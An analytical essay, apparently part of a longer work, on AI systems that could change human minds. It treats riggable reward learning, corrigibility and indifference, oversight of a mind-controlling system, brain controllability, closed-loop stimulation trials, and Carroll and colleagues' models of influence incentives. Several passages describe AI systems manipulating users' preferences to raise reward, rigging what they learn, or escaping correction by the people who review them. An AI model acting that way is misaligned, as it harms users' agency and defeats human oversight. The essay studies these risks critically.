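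*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes several degrees of influence with the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor depending on what a parent says. Banking brings ten points and medicine one. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask, and the paper calls this kind of learning riggable. If the parents are certain to agree, the child can only discover their answer, and the learning is uninfluenceable.

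They also show that an AI can influence what it learns without favouring any answer on average. In their example, a coin toss decides whether the AI plays white or black in a chess game, and its goal is normally for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse this goal, so that it wants its opponent to win. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will want white to win. But it will choose to reverse the goal, because it is much easier to lose a game on purpose than to win one.

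If a system with full mental control learned its values by asking people, it could rig their answers. To keep the system from influencing what it learned, its builders would have to tie its values to something it could not change, such as what people wanted before it was switched on. This would stop the system from choosing its own aims, but the system would also ignore any good reasons people later had for changing their minds.

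Armstrong's 2015 paper proposes indifference as a partial remedy. When the AI's values change from *u* to *v*, its score goes up by what it would have expected under *u* and down by what it expects under *v*. The two adjustments cancel any gain from causing or preventing the change. But an indifferent AI might have no reason to preserve the mechanism that lets people correct it. It would sacrifice everything it was going to value later for a tiny gain by its present values. Indifference also leaves the builders to decide which values the AI should end up with, which Armstrong considers the much bigger problem.

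Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that even an AI that does what people intend might leave them with less control over their lives. They criticise researchers for usually treating human intentions as if nothing outside the person caused them. An AI that gives people advice also helps to form their intentions, and changing what people want may be easier than providing it. The authors argue that AI systems will tend to change what people want even without wanting power, and that people may not notice, because they can feel in control when they are not. In their simulations, truthful AI systems that did not coerce anyone could change people's goals drastically, even when the systems' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

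Simple simulations can show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is with real people. The argument also applies best to a system judged by what people want after it has influenced them. A system that aimed only at what they want today would gain nothing by changing their wishes. Mitelut and colleagues address a different objection, that a system aligned with human intentions would protect people's agency anyway. They think such alignment can't be relied on to do this, and that preserving agency should be a separate aim with its own safeguards, perhaps including fixed limits on how much AI may influence values. They also propose that AI systems judge the long-term effects on human agency, since people may be unable to foresee them. This would be risky with full mental control, because the system would be assessing its own influence on the only people who could correct its assessment.

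### The operator's power and the first mistake

If the system obeys an operator, its aims are only as good as the operator's. A dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to carry out his orders, but such a system could make them willing. By Carlsmith's definition, AI that does what its user intended has not escaped control. A regime could therefore use an obedient system to control a whole population without any loss of control in his sense.

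Yudkowsky thinks the builders of a superintelligence are ordinary people who deserve no larger say in its aims than anyone else. He also wants to avoid giving people a reason to fight over it, as a system that obeyed its owner would. He imagines terrorists who are about to create a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. They would never accept his morality, but he could at most hope to persuade them to consult the considered wishes of all humanity, and he thinks other builders should take the same advice. This is a fair test for people who worry that they might be wrong, but it doesn't restrain people who are sure they are right.

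If the system can also change its operator's mind, he may believe he is giving orders when the system has produced the wishes behind them. Exempting him from this control would protect his judgement, but nobody else would be free to challenge his errors.

Well-meaning operators could still make a lasting mistake. Yudkowsky points out that Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by much of American life in 2000, including marriages between black and white people. If someone in 1800 had made everyone permanently content with the morals of the time, slavery might still seem normal. People corrected such errors partly because some kept objecting. Yudkowsky's own fear was that humanity would spend eternity wishing the programmers had acted differently.

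His answer is to have the system predict what people would come to regret and avoid doing it. This would help if the predictions were accurate. But if the system predicted wrongly and also removed the resulting regret, nobody could show that it had made a mistake.

### Who would review the God Machine

Harris asked who could regulate, challenge or even review the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu replied that a democratically elected assembly could review it regularly. For example, if people often committed a borderline act that the machine permitted, the assembly would have a stronger case for making the machine prevent it. But they think the machine should always prevent some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people without their consent, and always permit certain others. If members of the assembly were about to reclassify any of these acts, the machine would stop them. Persson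 and Savulescu admit that this limits democracy, but say that democracies make mistakes, citing Hitler's rise to power in 1933.

Some constitutions also put certain rights beyond amendment, but politicians can still object to such a rule, and citizens can replace the whole constitution. The God Machine would act on politicians' minds without their noticing. If the assembly voted to leave the permanent lists alone, its members could not know whether they themselves had judged the lists to be right or the machine had changed their minds. Their review would be of some use for borderline acts but almost none for the permanent lists, where a mistake would matter most.

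Somebody would also have to interpret the lists. Suppose the assembly was considering a bombing raid that would probably kill civilians. Elected politicians should be able to debate whether this counts as killing innocent people without their consent, but the machine would have to decide that before it knew whether to let them debate it. Harris thinks that any such machine would need to think for itself, so its designers could not rely on it to follow their programme. It might conclude that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to have neither. The example is far-fetched, and a machine with a short, precise list would be less likely to go wrong in this way. But if the machine did misread its list, the assembly could correct it only if the machine let them.

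### Limits from outside the system

The God Machine has a narrow task but very wide power, and only its instructions stop it from doing more. A device that could lift a patient's mood but could not change her other mental states would be much safer, because a fault in its instructions would not give it new abilities. As with Ruth's treatment, someone independent would still have to monitor it.

Carlsmith suggests that people might get most of the benefits of superintelligent AI from systems with narrower abilities or only short-term aims. He also thinks people should be willing to give up some benefits for safety. A mood device, for example, would give Ruth most of what she first wanted from her clinic. It would be useless to anyone who hoped to prevent every murder, and they would have to accept that for the sake of safety.

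A time limit like the one proposed for Ruth's treatment would be more useful for moods than for values, which may stay changed after the system stops. It also would not prevent permanent harm that can be done in a day.

Judges the system could not influence would help with both problems. Yudkowsky considered a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome before the builders started a superintelligence and answer only yes or no. He was unsure about the idea, partly because a judge from 1800 might well have rejected the year 2000. *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* also objects that working out what the system should aim at is just as urgent with a judge, who can reject a bad plan but not provide a good one.

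A judge who decides before a mind-controlling system starts has the great advantage that it cannot yet have affected her decision, but she has only predictions to go on. Judges who kept watching the system after it started would learn more, provided they stayed beyond its reach and had better evidence than the reports of contented users. They could compare those users with similar people whom the system had never affected. They should be able to stop the system without the operator's permission, and there should be several of them, since a single judge would have a great deal of power.

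Such judges could exist only if the system did not control everyone. A device that worked only through an implant might have full control over its patients and none over people without implants. The judges would be much safer if the device could not plan or hold a conversation, because a superintelligence might be able to change their minds without an implant.

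## Whether complete control of a mind is possible

No existing implant fully controls its patients. Whether anyone could build one is partly a question for control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems such as aircraft and power stations into a chosen state. It also depends on what brain scientists can measure and change, and on whether anyone could set a single belief without changing many others.

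### What a controller needs

To control something, an engineer needs a model that predicts what each input will do, a way to measure its current state, and inputs that can move it to any state she wants. Someone heating a house knows roughly how fast it loses warmth, has a thermometer and can turn up the boiler. But she can't use the boiler to cool the house in August, however good her thermometer is.

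The simplest models divide time into steps and assume that effects add up:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x(t) is a list of n numbers describing the state at time t, and u(t) is the input. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes which parts of the state the input affects directly. The system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. This is the case when the matrix [B, AB, A²B, ..., A^(n−1)B] has rank n. B contains the input's immediate effect, AB contains what remains of that effect one step later, and so on. Rank n means that combinations of these effects can move the state in every direction.

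Suppose a device acts only on a woman's arousal, meaning how alert and keyed up she is, but its operator wants to change her mood. Both numbers measure the distance from her usual level, so zero is normal. With invented figures, the model might be:

mood(t+1) = 0.9 × mood(t) + 0.2 × arousal(t)

arousal(t+1) = 0.8 × arousal(t) + u(t)

In matrix form, A = [[0.9, 0.2], [0, 0.8]] and B = [0, 1], so AB = [0.2, 0.8]. The test matrix has B and AB as its columns, which gives [[0, 0.2], [1, 0.8]]. Its determinant is −0.2, which is not zero, so the rank is 2 and the operator can steer her mood through her arousal. To take her from normal to a mood of 1 with normal arousal, he applies an input of 5 and then one of −4. After the first step, her arousal is 5 and her mood is still 0. After the second, her mood is 0.2 × 5 = 1 and her arousal is 0.8 × 5 − 4 = 0.

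If arousal has no effect on mood, the 0.2 becomes 0 and AB becomes [0, 0.8]. The matrix now has rank 1, and the operator can't steer her mood, even with a more powerful device. Her mood moves a tenth of the way back to normal at each step whatever he does.

Passing the test means that the operator can bring the woman to a cheerful, calm state, but he can't keep her there, because her mood falls to 0.9 at the next step. To hold it at 1, he must keep her arousal at 0.5, which leaves her slightly keyed up. The test also doesn't measure how large the inputs must be. If the 0.2 were 0.002, the rank would still be 2, but the operator would need inputs of 500 and −400, which might kill her.

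He also needs an accurate model. If the true figure is 0.1, his inputs of 5 and −4 will raise her mood only half as far as he planned. If he measures her mood, he can notice the error and correct it. Engineers call this closed-loop control. In open-loop control, he would apply his planned inputs without checking.

### Treating the brain as a network

In *Controllability of Brain Networks* (2014), Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues applied a linear model of this kind to the human brain. They scanned eight healthy adults three times each, divided each brain into 234 regions, and estimated how many nerve-fibre connections linked each pair. They used these estimates for the matrix A and the activity of each region for the state, then asked whether an input to one region could steer all 234.

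Instead of the rank test they used the controllability Gramian, a matrix that adds up the input's effects over time:

W = BBᵀ + ABBᵀA + A²BBᵀA² + ...

The system is controllable if this matrix is invertible, which requires all its eigenvalues to be above zero. The smaller an eigenvalue is, the more energy the input needs to move the state in the corresponding direction. Gu and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalue was above zero for every region they tried, and concluded that a single region could in theory control the whole brain, though they describe this as extremely hard in practice. The smallest eigenvalue averaged 2.5 × 10⁻²³ and the largest was always at least 1, so in this model the hardest change takes more than 10²² times as much energy as the easiest.

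In *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability* (2017), Tu, Rocha and colleagues doubted even the theoretical result. The standard deviation of the smallest eigenvalue was 4.8 × 10⁻²³, about twice its average, so they thought the eigenvalue could not be distinguished from zero. They repeated the analysis on four other sets of brain scans and always needed more than one control region. One set required about 30 of 110 regions, and the other three required between 16% and 25% of the regions.

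Gu and colleagues had also suggested that densely connected regions move the brain into many easily reached states, while weakly connected regions help it reach difficult ones. Tu and colleagues found the same pattern after randomly rewiring the networks, so the pattern may have little to do with how brains are organised.

Pasqualetti and others replied that the numerical method was at fault, and that a different method had shown that one region was enough. In response, Suweis, Tu and colleagues (*Brain Controllability*, 2019) accepted that the new method might be suitable, but objected that it had been applied only to a specific region of a specific network. Their more important objection was that a linear model is at best an approximation that holds near the brain's resting state, and the enormous inputs needed to control everything from one region would push the brain far outside that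 range. A proof that such inputs would work in the model is therefore poor evidence that they would work in a brain.

The critics' case is strong against control from a single region, but it doesn't rule out control from many regions at once. A surgeon could in principle put electrodes in a quarter of the brain, although it is hard to imagine doing so safely. *A complex network perspective on brain disease*, a 2025 review, still treats the power required, and whether it would be safe, as fundamental issues.

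Controlling the activity of 234 regions would also not be enough to control a mind. Believing that the bank closes at four and believing that it closes at five might involve almost the same activity in every region. To replace one belief with the other, an operator would need to know how neurons represent closing times.

### Guiding minds instead of controlling them

Medaglia, Zurn and colleagues (2016) discuss this problem in *Mind Control as a Guide for the Mind*. The group includes the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Danielle Bassett, one of the scientists behind the 2014 network study. They use "mind control" for everything from presenting evidence to stimulating the brain, which is much broader than full mental control. They argue that control theory could help doctors choose treatments, provided that scientists also work out the neural codes, the patterns of firing that carry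 particular thoughts and perceptions.

In a deliberately speculative example, four neurons represent a wine glass, and a controller stimulates them in sequence until they represent a bicycle. To do this with a real thought, the controller would need to know which neurons to stimulate and how they encode the thought, and it would need a device precise enough to drive them. Scientists know only part of how brain activity corresponds to thought, and different people's brains may perform the same task in different ways. The brain also changes with age, learning and stimulation itself, so a controller would have to keep revising its model. Medaglia and colleagues conclude that people can probably only "guide" the brain. Bassett went further, with an informed but unproven prediction. In the press release *Professors lead call for ethical framework for new 'mind control' technologies* (Medical Xpress,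 2017), she said she did not believe that anyone would ever be able to override a person's autonomy completely.

Medaglia and colleagues apply four principles of medical ethics. Non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harm, comes first, because deep brain stimulation can cause infection, depression, delusions and euphoria. Beneficence requires that the treatment do good overall. Stimulation for Parkinson's disease can improve a patient's movement but make the patient more impulsive, so they suggest pursuing one benefit while keeping other mental functions out of an undesirable range. Justice requires fair access and safeguards against an enhanced class that outcompetes everyone else. Autonomy forbids any involuntary use, including use that relies on social pressure or on poor people's need for the money a trial pays.

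These principles suit a clinic whose patients can refuse. They fit less well if the system could remove the wish to refuse, as in Ruth's case, because Medaglia and colleagues define explicit coercion as control against a person's "conscious will". The researchers do recommend improving informed consent and finding further safeguards to supplement it.

### What electrodes have done to mood

*Minding rights* (Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues, 2023) divides brain devices into those that measure brain activity, those that intervene in it and those that do both. The best-known brain-computer interfaces, such as those that let paralysed people move a cursor, measure activity so that the user can control a machine. Closed-loop control of a mental state requires a device that both measures and intervenes.

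*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes such a device in one patient, a 36-year-old woman whom drugs and electroconvulsive therapy had failed to help. Her doctors first placed ten electrodes in her brain for ten days and stimulated different sites while she rated her symptoms. A fast rhythm in her amygdala, a region involved in emotion, distinguished her worse periods from her better ones with about 77% accuracy. Stimulating a site near the front of the brain's reward pathway relieved her symptoms.

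The doctors then implanted a device that delivered six seconds of current whenever it detected the rhythm, up to 300 times a day. Her score on a 54-point depression scale fell from 33 to 14 in the first 12 days, and several months later it fell below 10, which counts as remission. She could not feel the current at the setting the doctors chose. When they raised it to a level she could feel, her symptoms sometimes got worse.

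This is probably the clearest case of a machine that tracks and corrects a person's mood, and it shows that such a machine can work without the patient feeling it. But the study had only one patient and no comparison with a switched-off device over the months of treatment, and her clinicians sometimes knew what stimulation she was receiving. These weaknesses matter because people with depression often improve when they expect to. Krystal, Chang and colleagues review the two largest controlled trials of continuous, open-loop stimulation in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*. In one, with 29 patients, 20% responded to real stimulation and 14% to a sham. In the other, with 90 patients, the figures were 20% and 17%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

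The mapping stage also revealed a problem for the linear model. UCSF's *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021) reports that stimulating one site might reduce the patient's anxiety and stimulating another might restore her pleasure in everyday activities, but the benefit of each site depended on her mental state at the time. In a linear model, an input adds the same amount whatever state the system is in. A device that had to produce any chosen state would therefore need a much more complicated model, probably a separate one for each person.

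Other groups have tried closed-loop stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, post-traumatic stress and binge eating. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* found only five such studies published between 2021 and 2024, none with more than five participants.

The newer results involve more people, though most come from open-loop devices. In November 2025 a team including the surgeon Bomin Sun and the psychiatrist Valerie Voon reported on 26 patients with severe depression, followed for up to a year. Neuroscience News reports that half improved significantly and a third reached remission. Patients knew their stimulators were on during the phase that produced these figures, and the blinded results had not yet been published. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* adds that a slow rhythm deep in the brain tracked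 passing states of anxiety. Voon told EurekAlert! that doctors could use this signal to turn stimulation up when a patient was anxious and down when she was not. That would be closed-loop control of anxiety, but Voon was describing a possible future treatment.

The largest recent trial, RECOVER, stimulated the vagus nerve in the neck instead of the brain. All 493 participants received an implant, but doctors switched on only half of the devices in the first year. ScienceAlert's *Vagus Nerve Stimulation Improves Severe Depression by 70%, Major US Trial Finds* describes the two-year results for 214 patients whose devices were on from the start. About 69% had improved meaningfully on at least one measure after a year, and more than 80% of those kept or extended their gains through the second. These results are impressive in people who had been depressed for 29 years on average. However, the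 second-year figures have no comparison group, and the device's maker paid for the trial, according to SciTechDaily's *Patients Once “Paralyzed by Life” Show Lasting Recovery With Implanted Nerve Therapy*. The device sends pulses at regular intervals without measuring mood. About a third of the patients who had not benefited after one year had improved by the end of the second, so a doctor could hardly use it to set a mood on a particular day.

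On 24 November 2026 a team at Zhejiang University announced a closed-loop system called DeepAxtiv. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that all six patients improved, with effects appearing within one to eight weeks, and that five reached remission. The team had no control group and had not published a paper. Popular Science's *A brain implant to treat depression gets FDA greenlight to start trials* reports that Motif Neurotech, an American company, received permission in April 2026 to test a blueberry-sized depression implant in about ten people for a year. The trial has not yet produced results.

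Closed-loop devices have a much better record with epilepsy than with depression. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* describes a long-term study in which patients had about 44% fewer seizures after one year and 75% fewer by the ninth. A seizure is an electrical event that often starts in a known place, so a device can detect and interrupt it. Depression has no agreed signature in brain activity, so researchers have had to look for a different one in each patient.

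### Pictures and sentences that drive the brain

Researchers have also controlled brain activity through the senses alone. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used an artificial neural network to predict how sites in a visual area of macaque monkeys' brains would respond to images. They adjusted the pixels of an image until the network predicted the activity they wanted, then showed the monkeys the result. The images raised activity at chosen sites above the levels that natural photographs had produced. The team also tried to make one site active while keeping its neighbours quiet, with less success. Each image appeared for a fraction of a second, and the researchers did not claim any lasting effect on the animals.

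Greta Tuckute and colleagues did something similar with language in a 2024 study. They recorded the brain activity of five people reading 1,000 sentences, and used a language model to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the language network, the brain regions that respond to speech and text. This is possible because, as *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* explains, the internal activity of such models resembles that of a human brain processing the same text. Tuckute's team then picked new sentences that the model predicted would raise or suppress activity. These sentences had the predicted effects in a few new participants for the seconds it took to read and respond to each one. Surprising, slightly ungrammatical sentences tended to produce strong responses, and plain ones weak responses.

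These experiments are closer to the mathematical idea of control than the depression trials are, because the researchers chose a target and used a model to find an input that would reach it. But the target was activity in the language network rather than a belief, and a reader's brain may respond strongly to an odd sentence about a talking carrot whether or not she believes it. Ordinary conversation can change what someone believes without anyone knowing the neural code, but the speaker then depends on how the listener interprets and judges what is said.

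### From these results to full control

Nobody in these studies set a specific belief, preference or intention. The human trials changed how depressed or anxious people were, and the laboratory experiments briefly changed activity in one part of the brain. The results also varied widely between patients, whereas full mental control would have to work on everyone. Since the patients wanted to get better, the trials provide no evidence about whether a device could change the mood of someone determined to resist it.

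The obstacles may shrink as scientists record from more neurons and AI systems build better models from the data. In *Thinking What We Want*, Dore-Horgan and Douglas imagine closed-loop devices that would detect the first signs of an unwanted thought and block it at the user's request. But blocking a thought requires less knowledge than creating one.

Beliefs present a further difficulty that better electrodes might not remove. In the 1970s the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a surgeon who tries to wire into a man, Tom, the false belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. A friend asks Tom whether he has any siblings, and Tom mentions the brother. When the friend asks the brother's name, Tom might realise that he has no brother and wonder why he said he did. Or he might insist that he has a brother in Cleveland and also that he is an only child. Dennett thinks the surgeon has not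 given Tom the belief in either case, because to believe that he has a brother, Tom must be ready to draw some of the obvious conclusions, such as that his parents had another child.

A surgeon with enough power could give Tom's invented brother a name, and give Tom childhood memories of him and a reason why he never visits. Tom might then really believe in him, but the surgeon would have changed a large part of Tom's picture of his own life. Tom's mother could still tell him the truth, so the surgeon would have to make him distrust her or keep repairing the belief. Some beliefs would be easier to install. For example, Tom could believe that there is a coin under his sofa without changing his mind about much else.

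People hold conflicting beliefs, so a controller wouldn't have to make all of a person's beliefs consistent. Dore-Horgan and Douglas imagine a man called Jon who doesn't want to believe that the planet is warming and trains his brain to resist the evidence. But Jon is keeping a belief he already has, which is easier than acquiring a new one that contradicts his memories. Someone else might be able to cause Jon to believe something even if, as some philosophers argue, people cannot believe things at will.

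If Dennett is right, no controller could give Tom a firm belief that he has a brother while leaving the rest of his mind as it was. Full mental control would then have to mean the power to bring about any mental state a person could be in, and many small changes of belief would require large changes elsewhere in the mind. The surgeon might find it easier to make Tom cheerful, since Tom could feel cheerful without believing anything new about his family.

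## What an AI that can change preferences would be trained to do

When developers train an AI system by scoring people's reactions to it, the system can raise its score either by serving people better or by changing them. Changing them may be easier, just as a surgeon who wanted a patient to be happy might find it easier to set his mood than to improve his life. Philosophers first discussed this problem as one about instructions.

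### The machine that makes people smile

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined programmers who give an AI the goal of making people smile. They expect it to tell jokes, but it paralyses everyone's facial muscles in a permanent smile. Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) describes a variant in which the goal is happiness and the AI puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, Bostrom calls such failures perverse instantiation, meaning that an AI does what people ask in a destructive way they did not foresee. An article from IEET, a think tank on new technology, explains that programmers might miss the danger because human biases and filters keep such methods from occurring to them, and that an AI may lack those filters.

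In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore calls this whole class of scenarios logically incoherent. He doubts that a system could be intelligent or sane if it forced a pleasure drug on people while they screamed in protest and still counted this as what they asked for. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an essay version of the paper, he adds that such a system would probably detect the incoherence in its own design and modify itself to become more stable.

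Developers usually train an AI by repeatedly adjusting it to score higher on some measure, rather than giving it an instruction like "make people smile" and leaving it to work out the meaning. If the measure counts smiles, training strengthens whatever produces smiles, even though a very capable system would surely know that its developers were hoping for jokes.

Loosemore's contradiction also depends on people screaming in protest. One of his critics suggested that a clever enough AI would not need force, because it could get people to want the drug. Loosemore answered that this was guesswork, and as a claim about AI in general it was. But an AI with full mental control could, by definition, make people want the drug. It could then drug everyone without protest, and people would sincerely say that it had done what they wanted.

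### A model in which people's judgements change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this worry mathematically. In its opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. It is unclear which Alice the assistant should obey. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She would then eat badly and be truly content, but the Alice who first asked for help would be horrified.

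Researchers usually model an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process. The process consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total score. Since the reward function never changes, the model cannot represent Alice's change of mind.

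The dynamic-reward version, or DR-MDP, has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S is the set of states of the outside world, and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of mental states the person could be in. Each mental state θ includes whatever affects how she judges events, including her beliefs, emotions and preferences. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Each mental state has its own reward function, so R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score a person in θ gives to moving from s to s′ through action a.

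A person in one mental state can judge things that happen while she is in another. Alice can say today what she thinks of the burger she will want next month, and next month she can say what she thinks of today's salad. Carroll and colleagues take R_θ to be whatever the best available method of learning preferences would infer about her at the time, so hunger and bias can affect the scores too.

The main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then does nothing, he returns to his original views. The original Bob gives each step 10 points if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him the theories, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist by then. The changed Bob gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to seeing more.

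Suppose the system's score at each step comes from Bob as he is at that step. Over H steps, leaving him alone earns 10H. If it influences him every time, his original self scores the first step and his changed self scores the rest, so it earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

Over two steps, influence yields no reward and inaction yields 20. Over three steps, influence yields 100 and inaction 30, so influence is the better option from the third step. Over ten steps, influence yields 800 and inaction 100.

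The original Bob would want the system never to show him the material, but the changed Bob would want it to always show him the material. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

### When changing someone pays

To say that a system influenced Bob, we need to know how he would have changed without it. The model uses an inaction policy for this comparison. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the different courses her mental states might take:

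P(θ₀, θ₁, ..., θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, ..., θ_{H−1} | inaction).

An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy for that objective influences the person. The definition deliberately includes changes that the system causes only as side effects.

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about when such incentives arise. It applies to cases with a finite number of possibilities, no chance events, and two mental states: the person's original one, θ_A, and a changed one, θ_B, which only an influencing action can bring about and from which she never returns. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average score per step, in the very long run, of following policy π from state s and mental state θ, where the person scores each step as she is at the time. Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the influencing action. If some policy π satisfies

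r̄(π, s′, θ_B) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_A) > ε

for a positive number ε, where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never influence her, then there is an influence incentive whenever the horizon H is long enough.

If the changed person would on average give higher scores than the original person ever could, a system that counts enough of the future will change her. Changing her may lose many points, but the loss is fixed and the gains keep adding up. If the change lost 1,000 points and then earned one extra point per step, the system would break even after about 1,000 steps. The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because he can recover, but the arithmetic is much the same.

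Developers might therefore try to make systems short-sighted. A system that looked only one or two steps ahead would leave the original Bob alone, and some kinds of influence take too many steps for such a system to learn. But a short-sighted system can also miss the harm its influence does later. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later. A recommender that counts only the next click will choose that headline, while one that looks further ahead will usually choose real news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this kind of clickbait.

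It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Suppose a video site chooses one video at a time, always the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and keeps retraining on the results. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if its predictions are good enough, the site will gradually come to make the same choices as a system that plans whole sessions.

### Serving the wishes a person started with

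Another natural remedy is to judge everything by what the person wanted before the system began. The original Bob would then be safe, because showing him a conspiracy theory would always score 110 points lower than doing nothing. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system began, it would keep him one. Even if he recovered, it would go back to showing him conspiracy theories, because it would still be judging by what he used to want.

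Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in and illustrate it with a cooking game. A player delivers finished dishes and at first has no interest in handling onions, but he likes it more each time he does it. A robot that served only his initial tastes would have a reason to block his way to the onions, even when using one would improve his score, because he might come to like handling them.

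A system that serves a person's initial wishes can also change that person. Derek Parfit described a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. In the version by Carroll and colleagues, the man, named Derek, does nothing about his ambition until his AI assistant motivates him. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. An assistant that serves his initial wishes will keep encouraging him however low his scores, because it considers only what he wanted before he changed.

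Human friends sometimes face this choice too. They might remind an unhappy poet how much he once wanted this life, but most would eventually listen to him, whereas an assistant trained on his initial wishes would have no reason to do so.

### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. In the table, r(θ, t) is the score that a person in mental state θ gives to step t, and Σ sums the scores over all H steps. The system maximises the expected value of its objective. Bob begins with his original views, and H is at least three.

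| Objective | What the system maximises | What it does to Bob | What it does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t), with θₜ his mental state at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Σ r(θ_H, t), with θ_H his mental state at the end | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial | Σ r(θ₀, t), with θ₀ his mental state at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
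| Natural-shift | Σ of r(θ, t), averaged over the mental states he would probably be in under inaction | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies under which his mental states develop as they would under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | r(θₜ, t), for the current step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged | Σ r(θ_P, t), with θ_P one mental state that the developer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
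| Unambiguously desirable | No single total: every mental state must score the policy at least as high as inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Real-time reward resembles what many recommender systems maximise, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. It can lead a system to do something that all of a person's possible selves oppose. In one example, a person's original self gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence, while her changed self gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Both selves prefer inaction. But over two steps, inaction earns only 10 points, while influencing her once and then stopping earns 25, so the system changes her to get the higher scores her new self gives.

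A defender of real-time reward might object that if Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should have scored it far below −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that the changed Bob could then raise his own scores, the original Bob could lower his again, and so on without end. They also doubt that the scores of two different selves can be measured on one scale. Training treats them as if they can, because it adds the clicks from before a change to the clicks from after it.

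Final reward gives a system even more freedom, because the person judges everything by the preferences she has at the end. A single step is then enough to make converting Bob worthwhile. This objective resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people compare finished answers and training strengthens the style they prefer. If flattery or a confident tone affects their comparison, the chatbot can learn to use it.

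Natural-shift reward is meant to avoid lock-in by using the preferences a person would have developed without the system. It fails Derek because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. It also does not reward helping anyone develop better than she would have alone. The constrained objective avoids this kind of failure by forbidding the system to change the course of a person's mental states, but a system that may not change its users could hardly work as a tutor or a therapist. Myopic reward makes a system less useful and still leads it to choose clickbait.

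With privileged reward, the developer must decide which of a person's possible selves is right. Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more is an objective of this kind. If the developer chooses well, there may be nothing wrong with the results. But the example of the ambitious Derek shows that a system can serve one self by turning the person into another.

The last objective is the most cautious. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

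EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to θ. The system must also avoid waste: if another policy that passes this test is better for some mental state and worse for none, it should follow that one. The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The system can persuade Taylor to do either, and the cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that either career is better than staying stuck. But the original Bob objects to the conspiracy theories, so the only policy that passes in his case is inaction.

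### Why the numbers cannot decide

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that finding a ninth objective would be enough. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. Her AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she has energy and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, even though she knows she will resent it.

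The numbers in Diana's case are the same as in Bob's. The tired Diana gives −100 to a nudge and 10 to peace and quiet, and the energetic Diana gives 100 to a nudge and −100 to not getting one. Many people think the trainer should nudge Diana, or at least that it may, but almost nobody thinks the other system should convert Bob. An objective that depends only on these numbers must treat both cases alike, so if those judgements are right, it will be wrong about at least one case.

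Adding more information to the model, such as the fact that exercise is healthy and the conspiracy theories are false, would help, but someone must still decide which facts count in favour of which self. Treating a person's mental state as just another part of the world and using a single reward function for everything does not help, because that function would still have to assign a value to Bob being a contented conspiracy theorist. Once developers have settled on an objective, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a fixed reward function, so the hard part is choosing the objective.

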